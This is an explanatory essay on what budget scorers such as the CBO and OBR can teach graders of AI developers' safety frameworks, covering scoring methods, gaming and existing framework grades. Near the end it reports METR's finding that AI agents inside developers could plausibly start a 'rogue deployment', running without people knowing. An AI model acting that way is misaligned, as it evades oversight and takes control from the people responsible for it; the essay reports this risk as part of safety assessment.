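# Scoring AI safety commitments: what independent budget scorers can teach

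## What do budget scorers do, and what is there to score in an AI safety framework?

Budget scoring means estimating, by set rules, how a proposed law would change a government's spending, revenue and debt. The body that makes the estimate is called a scorer, and the estimate it publishes is the score. A bill's score is an amount of money over a fixed span of years. The best-known scorer is the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which has worked for Congress since 1975. Many other countries have a fiscal council, an independent public body that assesses the government's budget plans or forecasts.

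Since 2023, AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. These policies can be scored in a similar way, and outside groups have started to grade them. Authors who know the scoring rules write to satisfy them, a problem that budget scorers have faced for fifty years and that anyone grading safety frameworks also faces.

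### Who the budget scorers are and whom they serve

Until 1974, the executive branch did the budget scorekeeping in Washington (Michigan Public, *What's the CBO?*, 2025). Congress therefore relied on the president's officials to estimate the cost of the president's plans. By the early 1970s, it was also in open dispute with President Nixon, who was refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limited the president's power to withhold funds and gave Congress its own estimator, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). CBO began work on 24 February 1975 under the economist Alice Rivlin, according to an archived CBO page.

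The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes budget forecasts and estimates what proposals would cost. Its introduction to its own work (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) describes a forecast that runs ten years ahead and assumes that current laws on spending and revenue generally stay in place. This forecast is the baseline, the projected course of events without the proposal, and a bill's score is the difference the bill would make to it. Congress requires an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and CBO publishes about a thousand a year. The estimates are advisory, and the Budget Committees enforce the budget rules. CBO makes no policy recommendations because those would involve value judgments. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director for a four-year term, and the director hires the staff of about 270 without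 regard to party.

The professional staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimates the effect of changes to income, estate, excise and payroll taxes. Congress created the committee in 1926, and its members come from both chambers. The law requires CBO to use the staff's estimates in its own, so a large bill can have two scorers. For the 2022 reconciliation legislation, the Joint Committee's staff estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants.

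Britain adopted the idea later and in a different form. The Treasury used to write the official economic forecast, and the chancellor had the last word on it, even though it was used to test the chancellor's own fiscal targets. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 handed the forecast to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which Parliament established in law the following year. The OBR reports to Parliament and to the Treasury, which funds it. Government departments still produce the first costings of tax and welfare measures, and the OBR scrutinises them and decides whether to endorse them. It also judges whether the government is more likely than not to meet its own fiscal targets, which CBO never does. It may not examine alternative policies, so it cannot cost an opposition party's manifesto.

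The Dutch CPB, a forecasting bureau that dates from 1945 and sits formally within a ministry, has costed election programmes since 1986 for parties that ask. Canada and Australia have parliamentary budget offices that serve legislators, much as CBO does. Sweden's Fiscal Policy Council, a small panel made up mostly of academics, reviews whether the government is keeping to its fiscal goals, but doesn't write the official forecast or cost bills. Since 2013, EU law has required euro-area governments to let independent bodies produce or endorse the forecasts behind their budgets and monitor compliance with fiscal rules.

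So "a CBO for AI" could mean a body that projects where risk is heading, one that estimates how a promise would change that risk, or one that rules on whether a developer kept the promise. These are separate jobs, and of the bodies above, only the OBR comes close to doing all three.

### The parts of a safety framework

An AI safety framework first sets out the risks it covers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Their most common concerns were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that automate AI research. But Cohere, a Canadian developer, writes mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and much less about catastrophic risks.

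For each risk, the developer then sets a threshold, the level of AI capability or risk at which the framework calls for action. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

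When a model crosses a threshold, its developer is supposed to apply mitigations, which are measures that lower risk. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit what users can do with a released model, by filtering its outputs or monitoring its use. OpenAI commits to withholding a model that reaches the "High" level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

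Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how these pieces should fit together, drawing on risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The developer first states a risk tolerance, which is the most harm it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. It then chooses measurable indicators of the risk and of how well the mitigations work, and pairs them in an if-then rule. If the risk indicator reaches one value, the mitigation indicator must reach another. The developer uses a model of how the harm would occur to show why that pairing keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. Real frameworks fall well short of this, and their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition to define them.

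The pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required mitigations are not in place. At the end of 2025, METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only deployment conditions, Magic and NVIDIA had only development conditions, and Cohere had neither. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

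The remaining part is governance, which covers who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, who can overrule that decision, and who checks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of each threat. The company's leadership can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the leadership to give up that power.

### From the first framework to the Seoul commitments

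METR introduced the idea of an AI safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, four days before governments made publishing a framework an international expectation.

That happened at the AI summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Four more companies joined later. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", a company that could not do so would not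 develop or deploy the model at all. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. They also agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", a commitment any future scorer will want to hold them to.

The deadline at least got companies to publish. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected and dated every public version of the frameworks up to July 2026. Seven of the twelve frameworks first appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris summit. One of those seven, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a draft, and xAI published the finished version in August.

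| Developer | Framework | First published | Newest version in Zhu's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | 1.0, July 2024 |
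| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, now Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | no later version |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | no later version |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, now Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |
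| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | no later version |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | no later version |

Anthropic's version 3.4 was still its newest in November 2026, going by METR's *Published company policies*.

Eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline and still had no framework for severe risks at the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. By July 2026, Zhipu, now trading as Z.ai, still had no framework. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had never signed, had none either. The Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework.

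### The problem the two share

A member of Congress who wants a bill to pass controls its wording and benefits from a low cost estimate. Committee staff can show a draft to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in confidence, look at the preliminary estimate and rewrite the draft before the proposal becomes public. CBO presents this as a normal part of its service. It helps committees drop ideas that would cost too much, but it also lets them look for the wording that scores best. The National Taxpayers Union (2024), a group that campaigns for lower taxes and spending, says lawmakers are well aware of the scoring rules and "know how to take advantage of them". It also notes that CBO has struggled with delays in getting data from federal agencies, so CBO often knows less than the people who run the programmes whose costs it estimates.

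A developer has a bigger advantage. It writes the framework, tests its own models against the thresholds and decides how much of the results to publish. It can also change the text at any time. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers, and 230 of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where the developer published some account of its changes, a reader could not fully identify about two-thirds of the material changes, including additions, from that account. The exact shares are uncertain because AI models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction and no second person coded independently, but recoding by other models still showed a tilt towards weakening.

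Developers also have reasons to care about their scores. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies respond to public ratings, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Laws in the European Union and California also now refer to the frameworks directly.

The House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned CBO's first report on AI, which covered the technology's effects on the economy and the federal budget rather than safety commitments. The comparison here between bills and safety frameworks is not based on an existing proposal for an AI budget office.

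The comparison is worth pursuing because the same gimmicks appear in budget proposals and AI safety frameworks. A gimmick is a change that improves the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Deferral puts the welcome part of a proposal where the scorer will count it and leaves the hard part for later, as when a developer promises to develop a mitigation it has not yet specified. A vague trigger makes action depend on a condition so loose that nobody has to declare it met. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" governing steps as serious as a pause in development. A chosen baseline makes a proposal look good by comparison. Several developers measure the risk from their own models against the risk competitors' models already pose, so if the whole industry lowered its standards together, none of them would score any worse.

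## How does a budget scorer turn a bill into a number?

A scorer starts with the text of a bill and ends with a table of amounts, and a gimmick can enter at any step in between. H.R. 8283, a short bill aimed at foreign copying of American AI models, illustrates the steps. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved it in April 2026. The bill would require federal agencies to identify foreign entities that illicitly obtain a model's technical characteristics to build or improve another model. The Commerce Department would share information about these threats with the models' American owners, and the foreign entities would face export controls and sanctions.

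The cost estimate, CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), followed five weeks later. Its main lines, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | 2026 | 2026–2031 | 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | * | * | * |
| Revenues | * | * | * |
| Increase or decrease in the deficit | * | * | * |
| Spending subject to appropriation | * | 35 | not estimated |

Direct spending, also called mandatory spending, is money that agencies can pay out without a yearly vote, as with Social Security. Spending subject to appropriation, or discretionary spending, happens only if Congress provides the money in an appropriation act. The deficit line combines the first two lines and excludes discretionary spending. An asterisk means CBO estimated a negligible effect, between minus $500,000 and plus $500,000. "Not estimated" means CBO made no estimate, because its estimates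 for discretionary programmes usually stop after five years.

### From the text to a total

CBO first works out what a bill would require. H.R. 8283, for example, calls for information-sharing and reports to Congress. Based on similar federal programmes, CBO estimated that the extra work, including online platforms for threat information, would take the equivalent of five full-time employees. Their pay and the operating expenses would come to $7 million a year from 2027, or $35 million by 2031.

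A bill's text often doesn't specify the work it would require. In a primer on uncertainty, CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2019 bill that directed the Department of Education to study the physical condition of every public school in the country. The department could have sent inspectors to every school or relied on existing data and a sample. After talking to experts, CBO assumed a sample, which made its estimate lower than if it had assumed extensive site visits. CBO also doesn't have to accept an agency's reading of a bill. The Indian Health Service thought another 2019 bill could oblige it to treat many more prisoners. After also consulting committee staff and the bureau that runs the prisons, CBO decided that the bill would only clear up confusion over who was responsible, and estimated no significant cost.

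The analysts measure the bill against the baseline, which generally assumes that current law will not change. Congress wrote exceptions to this assumption into the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985. CBO must assume that most spending programmes costing over $50 million a year continue after they expire, that Social Security keeps paying full benefits after its trust fund runs out, and that certain expiring taxes, mainly on fuel and air travel, continue. According to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), these assumptions account for $3.1 trillion of the deficits it projected in January 2025 for the decade to 2035. Renewing one of these programmes has no official cost because the baseline already includes the renewal. The 2025 baseline dispute was about whether to treat expiring tax cuts the same way.

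CBO uses a different benchmark for discretionary programmes. It compares them with the money that Congress has already appropriated or authorised, as its then deputy director testified to Congress (Hadley 2018, *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*). A bill that extends a programme for another year at the same funding therefore shows a cost.

CBO then estimates how people, companies and agencies would respond. It expected H.R. 8283 to lead to more refusals of export licences, and so to more penalties for breaking export law. The bill affects revenue and direct spending only because penalties count as revenue and agencies can spend part of them without a further vote. CBO expected very few additional offenders, which is why the estimate shows asterisks.

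Other responses are much harder to predict. In 2012 the Supreme Court made it optional for states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and CBO had to predict how many would. It estimated what share of the affected population lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, without trying to guess what each state would do. It based this estimate on states' past choices and the costs and benefits they faced.

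Next, CBO subtracts the baseline from its projection under the bill for each year, and both figures are uncertain. A 2024 farm bill would have capped growth in the cost of the food basket that determines food-stamp benefits. The savings depended on how fast that cost would otherwise have grown, and CBO's baseline assumed that government reviews scheduled for 2027 and 2032 would raise it. If the reviews left the cost unchanged, the cap would save less than CBO had estimated, even if it worked as written.

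CBO adds up the yearly differences without discounting later years. By convention it also leaves out the interest on any extra borrowing, so a bill that spends $10 billion this year and nothing afterwards scores as $10 billion.

The published figure is a single amount from the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Congress needs exact amounts because its budget resolutions give each committee a specific allocation. When an estimate is especially uncertain, CBO explains why but rarely gives a range. Working out a range would delay the estimate, and there is less data on the likelihood of different outcomes than on averages. The H.R. 8283 estimate has no range.

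The estimate also doesn't address whether the bill would stop anyone from copying an AI model. CBO estimates a bill's effect on the budget, so a useless bill can score well. A scorer of safety frameworks couldn't leave out effectiveness so easily, because the frameworks are meant to lower risk.

### Rules that limit gaming

Written guidelines prevent some of the more obvious tricks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, publishes the sixteen current ones in *Appendix A—Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025). OMB, CBO and the House and Senate Budget Committees all use them, and all four must agree to any change. So a party that holds the White House and both chambers still needs CBO's consent to rewrite a guideline for one bill.

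Some of the guidelines keep agencies from using leases to make a purchase look smaller. An agency that wants a building could sign a long lease and show a small payment each year instead of the purchase price. The guidelines require scorers to count such a lease at its full value at the start, unless it passes six tests. For example, the lease can't run for more than 75 percent of the building's economic life, and the payments can't be worth more than 90 percent of the building's market value. Exact limits like these are easy to apply, but an agency can write a lease that falls just under them, such as one that runs for 74 percent of the building's life.

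A bill gets no credit for the proceeds of selling public property if the sale would lose the government money once scorers count the income it gives up. Moving a programme from one budget category to another doesn't help a bill comply with a budget agreement either, unless the agreement assumed the move. Under another guideline, scorers ignore language in a purchase or lease that tries to limit how much of the government's obligation is recorded, because the government still owes the money.

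The guideline on administrative spending is more debatable. If a law gives an agency direct spending for administration, scorers cannot credit the law with any resulting savings or extra revenue. Without that rule, a sponsor could pay for almost anything by promising that better-funded inspectors will catch more fraud. But the rule also leaves out real savings from the fraud that inspectors do catch. Keith Hall, a former CBO director, has proposed changing it.

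CBO doesn't give a bill credit for laws that a future Congress might pass, because a sponsor could then spend now and claim savings that others are supposed to vote for later. If spending depends on a later appropriation, the scorers charge it to that later law. CBO is less strict about the executive branch. When the administration formally proposes a new regulation, CBO usually puts half of its estimated effect into the baseline, then the full effect once the regulation is final. It ignores intentions that officials have not set out in a clear, official and public action. But scoring the law as written lets a sponsor make a tax cut look cheap by giving it an expiry date that nobody expects to hold.

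When direct spending in a bill depends on an executive action or another event that scorers normally estimate, they must estimate whether and when it will happen. A sponsor therefore can't keep a cost out of the score by making it conditional. For example, a 2023 rail safety bill would have reimbursed communities for responding to hazardous material spills. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year.

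Scorers are supposed to treat similar provisions alike, whichever party or committee wrote them. In a conference talk, *The Intersection of Legislative Drafting and Federal Budgeting*, CBO's general counsel explains that the guidelines promote consistency over time, across programmes and among the scorers (Hadley, 2024). This makes it harder to get a better score by relabelling a programme. For example, a private non-profit collects fees from telecommunications companies and spends them on widening access to phone and internet services, but the money still counts as federal spending. Otherwise Congress could make the budget look smaller by handing programmes to non-profits.

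The separate lines for direct and discretionary spending prevent another kind of false saving. H.R. 8283 authorises work but provides no money for it, so its $35 million is not counted in the deficit line. If the two kinds of spending shared a line, a sponsor could offset a real tax cut by cutting appropriations that Congress had not yet made and might never make.

Below its main lines, the H.R. 8283 estimate gives short answers about costs that those lines could miss. Two of them cover the four decades starting in 2037, just after the budget window closes. CBO expects the bill to raise direct spending by less than $2.5 billion in any of those decades and not to add to deficits. These answers are much cruder than the ten-year figures, but they discourage sponsors from putting a programme's main costs in year eleven. Another answer shows that the pay-as-you-go law applies, so OMB would add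 the bill's effects on direct spending and revenue to its running tally of new laws. If that tally shows a net cost at the end of a session, the law calls for automatic spending cuts.

The remaining answers cover costs that a bill imposes on others. Without them, Congress could make a policy look free by shifting its costs to someone else. H.R. 8283 would impose no mandate on state, local or tribal governments, but it would require private companies to screen their foreign transactions and give up some business. CBO expects the cost of that mandate to fall well below the legal threshold of $214 million a year.

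### Conventional and dynamic scoring

The longest-running argument about method is over how much of the economy an estimate should include. A conventional estimate covers many changes in behaviour, such as how many people claim a benefit, but assumes that the bill doesn't change the economy's total output. Dynamic scoring also includes the bill's effects on work, investment and productivity, and how those changes affect the budget.

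Immigration bills show how much an estimate can depend on whether the scorer holds total economic output fixed. In 2022, CBO estimated that a provision giving more green cards to people with advanced science and engineering degrees would cost about $3 billion over a decade. The estimate counted the benefits the newcomers would claim but not the taxes on their earnings, because CBO held output fixed, which meant that anything they earned would reduce other people's pay. Eight years earlier, CBO had included those taxes in its estimate for a similar bill and found a saving of $110 billion. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024), in *Dynamic Scoring*, cite these estimates to argue that Congress should consider asking for fuller estimates more often. The two bills weren't identical, but when Elmendorf and Williams had both methods applied to a single proposal of this kind, the result also changed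 from a slight cost to a growing saving.

The most practical objection to dynamic estimates is the time they take. Besides their published estimates, CBO and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation provide thousands more in private each year, often at short notice. House rules already call for a dynamic estimate, where practicable, if a bill's gross budgetary effects reach 0.25 percent of national output in any year, about $70 billion to $100 billion. Of roughly 2,700 estimates published between 2019 and January 2024, very few came close to that threshold. Elmendorf and colleagues accept that dynamic estimates will remain slower. They suggest investing in questions that Congress revisits often and that are well researched, so that CBO can reuse its models.

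Critics also say that the extra effects are too uncertain to include, but leaving an effect out amounts to estimating it at zero, which may be the worse guess. Suppose an effect is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2. A scorer who always leaves it out has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 1.2. A scorer who ranks the possible effects correctly and keeps the estimates modest, at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 respectively, has an error of 0.6. But one who ranks them correctly and exaggerates, with estimates of −3, −1, 2 and 4, has an error of 1.6, which is worse than leaving the effect out. So the argument for dynamic scoring holds only where there is enough evidence to keep the estimates from varying too widely.

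Most bills have a tiny effect on the whole economy, which critics give as another reason not to estimate it. But the effect can be large relative to the rest of a bill's score, as with the green cards, and even a modest estimate can settle an argument, such as whether a tax cut pays for itself. For four tax bills between 2015 and 2018, the Joint Committee on Taxation's staff found that economic effects would offset between 5 and 26 percent of the conventional cost. The 26 percent was for the 2017 tax law, whose estimated cost fell from $1,456 billion to $1,071 billion, a large correction but far from enough for the law to pay for itself.

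Whether a more complex method would hurt a scorer's credibility is harder to settle. Members of Congress have to accept the scorer's numbers before they can bargain over them, and they find a simple, stable method easier to follow. Elmendorf and colleagues answer that a scorer also loses credibility by ignoring an effect that everyone expects, and that CBO has made its methods more complex before, notably for health care. G. William Hoagland, who started at CBO in 1976, praises the paper in a published comment but worries about how politicians will use the idea. He points out that in August 2024 both presidential candidates cited economic growth when asked how they would pay for their plans.

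An estimate that includes a bill's economic effects also depends on more choices, such as how to assume Congress will pay for it. CBO found that the economic effects of increasing infrastructure spending would cut its budgetary cost by about a third if Congress paid for it by cutting other spending that wasn't investment, but raise the cost by about a quarter if Congress borrowed the money. Sometimes CBO also lacks the evidence it needs. When asked to score a 2023 bill meant to speed up permits for energy projects, it said it lacked the information to determine how many projects would result.

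A scorer must therefore choose between a narrow score that it can defend line by line and a fuller one that comes closer to what people want to know but relies on models critics can dispute. Anyone grading safety frameworks faces the same choice. It is fairly easy to check whether a framework has a measurable threshold and names a matching mitigation. Estimating how far the framework lowers the chance of a catastrophe would be much more useful, but the evidence for that is more like the evidence on permits than that on taxes.

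### How accurate the projections have been

After each fiscal year, CBO compares its projections with what happened. It adjusts the projections for laws passed in the meantime, using the official estimates of those laws. For fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) reviewed the projections it had made in June 2024, a few months before the year began:

| | Error for 2025 | Average size of past errors |
|---|---|---|
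| Total revenue | 6% too low | 6% |
| Corporate income taxes | 9% too low | 18% |
| Customs duties | 61% too low | 9% |
| Total spending | 2% too low | 3% |
| Medicaid | 10% too low | 4% |
| Social Security | under 0.5% | 1% |
| Deficit, as a share of national output | 0.7 points too high | 1.1 points |

The averages cover roughly the past three or four decades, depending on the budget line. An average miss of 1.1 percent of national output would have been more than $300 billion in 2025, a large error for a projection made so close to the year in question. The errors vary widely by line. CBO can project Social Security closely because the program's rules and number of recipients change slowly, while corporate tax receipts are far harder to predict.

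CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion, almost entirely because the new administration raised tariffs. Under its rules, CBO doesn't try to predict such policy changes. Without customs duties, the error in CBO's deficit projection falls from 0.7 to 0.3 percent of national output. Anyone who judges a scorer by its errors has to separate poor estimates from policy changes that its rules required it to ignore.

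The previous year's review found errors in the opposite direction. CBO (2025) found that it had underestimated 2024 spending by 6 percent and the deficit by 1.1 percent of national output. CBO publishes the data and code behind these evaluations so that others can repeat them.

The reviews test the baseline more than they test the scores. Any error in the estimate for a new law goes into the total, so the result doesn't show which law caused it. The annual review also covers a year near the start of the projection, while most scores cover ten years. An individual score is hard to check because once a law is in force, nobody can observe the budget without it. According to OMB's *Section 21—Overview of Scoring Legislation* (2025), the agency never rescores a law after scoring it for budget enforcement.

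In 2022, Congress gave the IRS extra money for enforcement, and CBO estimated that the money would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. A Republican member of the House Budget Committee later said the true figure was $1.3 billion and asked what had gone wrong. CBO replied that it had already lowered its projections in early 2024, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. But the $1.3 billion came only from specific efforts to collect from wealthy people who had not filed returns or paid what they owed. The IRS had not tracked everything it collected with the new money, so CBO could not determine how far off its estimate was.

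## Who grades AI developers' safety commitments today, and what do the grades measure?

The groups that grade AI developers each use their own questions, evidence and scale. Their grades often disagree, partly because they measure different things. Washington's budget scorers share one set of written guidelines, but nobody has written anything similar for AI safety frameworks.

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above 80 percent. One grader might judge how definite the promise is. Another might examine its design, asking whether the test detects real danger and whether 80 percent is a safe threshold. A third might check performance, meaning whether the developer tested every model and withheld those that scored too high. These three grades can differ, because a precise promise can rest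 on a poor test and a developer with a vague policy may be careful in practice.

### An early rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung tried to cover most of this in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. By their count, only four companies had published a framework at the time. Their rubric has seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators.

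Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern the framework's design. Credibility is how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the developer follows it, and robustness is whether it allows for uncertainty. The grader uses feasibility, compliance and empowerment to forecast performance, judging how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to meet them, and whether the staff in charge have the power to carry them out. The remaining criteria, transparency and external scrutiny, cover whether outsiders can understand the framework and check it.

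To judge a framework's credibility, a grader looks for a clear causal path from its tests and thresholds to lower risk. Matching the rest of the industry doesn't count as proof. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training the most advanced models until someone can formally verify that they are safe, so a company could follow every current best practice and still get a poor grade.

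Each criterion gets a letter from A to F, including E. A C means the effort falls just short of what the stakes call for. The paper suggests that outside researchers could grade by survey or in a Delphi study, where they grade, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then grade again. An auditor with access to confidential information and key staff could also do the grading.

The paper gives only sample grades, for five unnamed frameworks. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that neighbouring letter grades may be hard to tell apart, and that the rubric weights all criteria equally even though they are unlikely to matter equally. Later graders got more consistent results by asking narrower questions, which mostly meant leaving out design.

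### What the frameworks promise

In a study carried out at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of twelve frameworks. They broke the ideal framework into 65 criteria, each with a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it will accept for each type of risk, which it might measure in economic damage for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons.

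Every framework gets one of seven marks on each criterion. It gets 0 percent if it never mentions the matter, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, 25 for partial treatment with few details, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 for a thorough approach with minor gaps. The top marks are 90 and 100. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought it took more precision to distinguish no treatment from minimal treatment. They then weight the marks by each criterion's importance and combine them into scores for four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

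For example, Amazon's framework scored 74 percent on security measures because it spends nearly three pages on them and names its encryption standards. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0. xAI may protect its models well, but its framework doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Frameworks also score lower for discretionary language, such as "we may consider" instead of "we will". Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should state, before a risk appears, what the company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. A company that leaves its options open gives them little to examine. On some criteria, a company can make up for discretionary language by letting outside auditors verify what it does.

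However, the marks are too coarse to reflect every difference in wording. OpenAI and xAI both got 50 percent for their policies on pausing. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" at its highest capability level until safeguards are ready, while xAI's says only that it "may" shut down a system temporarily if the risks are unjustifiable.

| | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
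|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
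| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

These scores are low, but the industries behind the benchmark have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's 34 percent measures how close its text comes to the benchmark, not the share of risk that Anthropic removes.

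For the last row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest mark any company got on each criterion, using the usual weights. A framework that matched those marks would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could apparently promise much more without inventing anything. This conclusion is most convincing for governance, where the combined score is 75 percent and the practices, such as risk committees and internal audits, are familiar from banking. The combined score is only 39 percent for risk analysis, where some of the methods may not exist yet.

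The 54 percent may still be optimistic. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42, for instance, got 90 percent for both its risk committee and its annual external audits. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies with less advanced models may be under less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish.

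Even a perfect score would not show that a company's commitments are well designed. A company can earn good marks for having a capability threshold but set it so high that dangerous models don't reach it. It can also promise an outside audit and choose an auditor with little expertise. The researchers say they would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work to judge such choices. One criterion does cover whether a company justifies its pairing of thresholds and safeguards, but no company scored above 50 percent on it.

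The text also doesn't show whether the company kept its promises. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results for its models, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

The scores also go out of date. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, so the top score in the table is for a policy no longer in force.

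### Whether companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues graded companies on how well they kept eight commitments. The Biden administration obtained these commitments from fifteen companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They overlap with safety frameworks on topics such as testing and the security of model weights, and also cover child protection and the labelling of AI-generated images.

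The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points, or 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest with 13.3 percent. The published paper gives the average as 53.3 percent in its results and 54 percent in its abstract.

The promises were vague, so scoring them took judgment, even with yes-or-no questions instead of a seven-step scale. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6 percent. Because the companies earned about half the available points, two people awarding the same number of points at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

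Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they had no models that generated either. All sixteen got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got its child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere.

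The graders were stricter with companies that praised themselves. Salesforce presented its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, as fulfilling one commitment. Salesforce got no point because it didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published, because that gave every company control over its own score. This makes a zero harder to interpret than a point, since a company may have kept a commitment without publishing evidence of it. With one exception, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, a subject on which a careful company may have good reason to say little. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as performance, and they favor companies with the staff to document everything.

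Solving this problem requires access to the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one attempt, its first Frontier Risk Report. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used those models themselves. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without people knowing. METR could not have reached this finding from public documents. The finding is about the risk itself, though, and a company could have kept every promise in its framework and still have that risk.

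### The AI Safety Index

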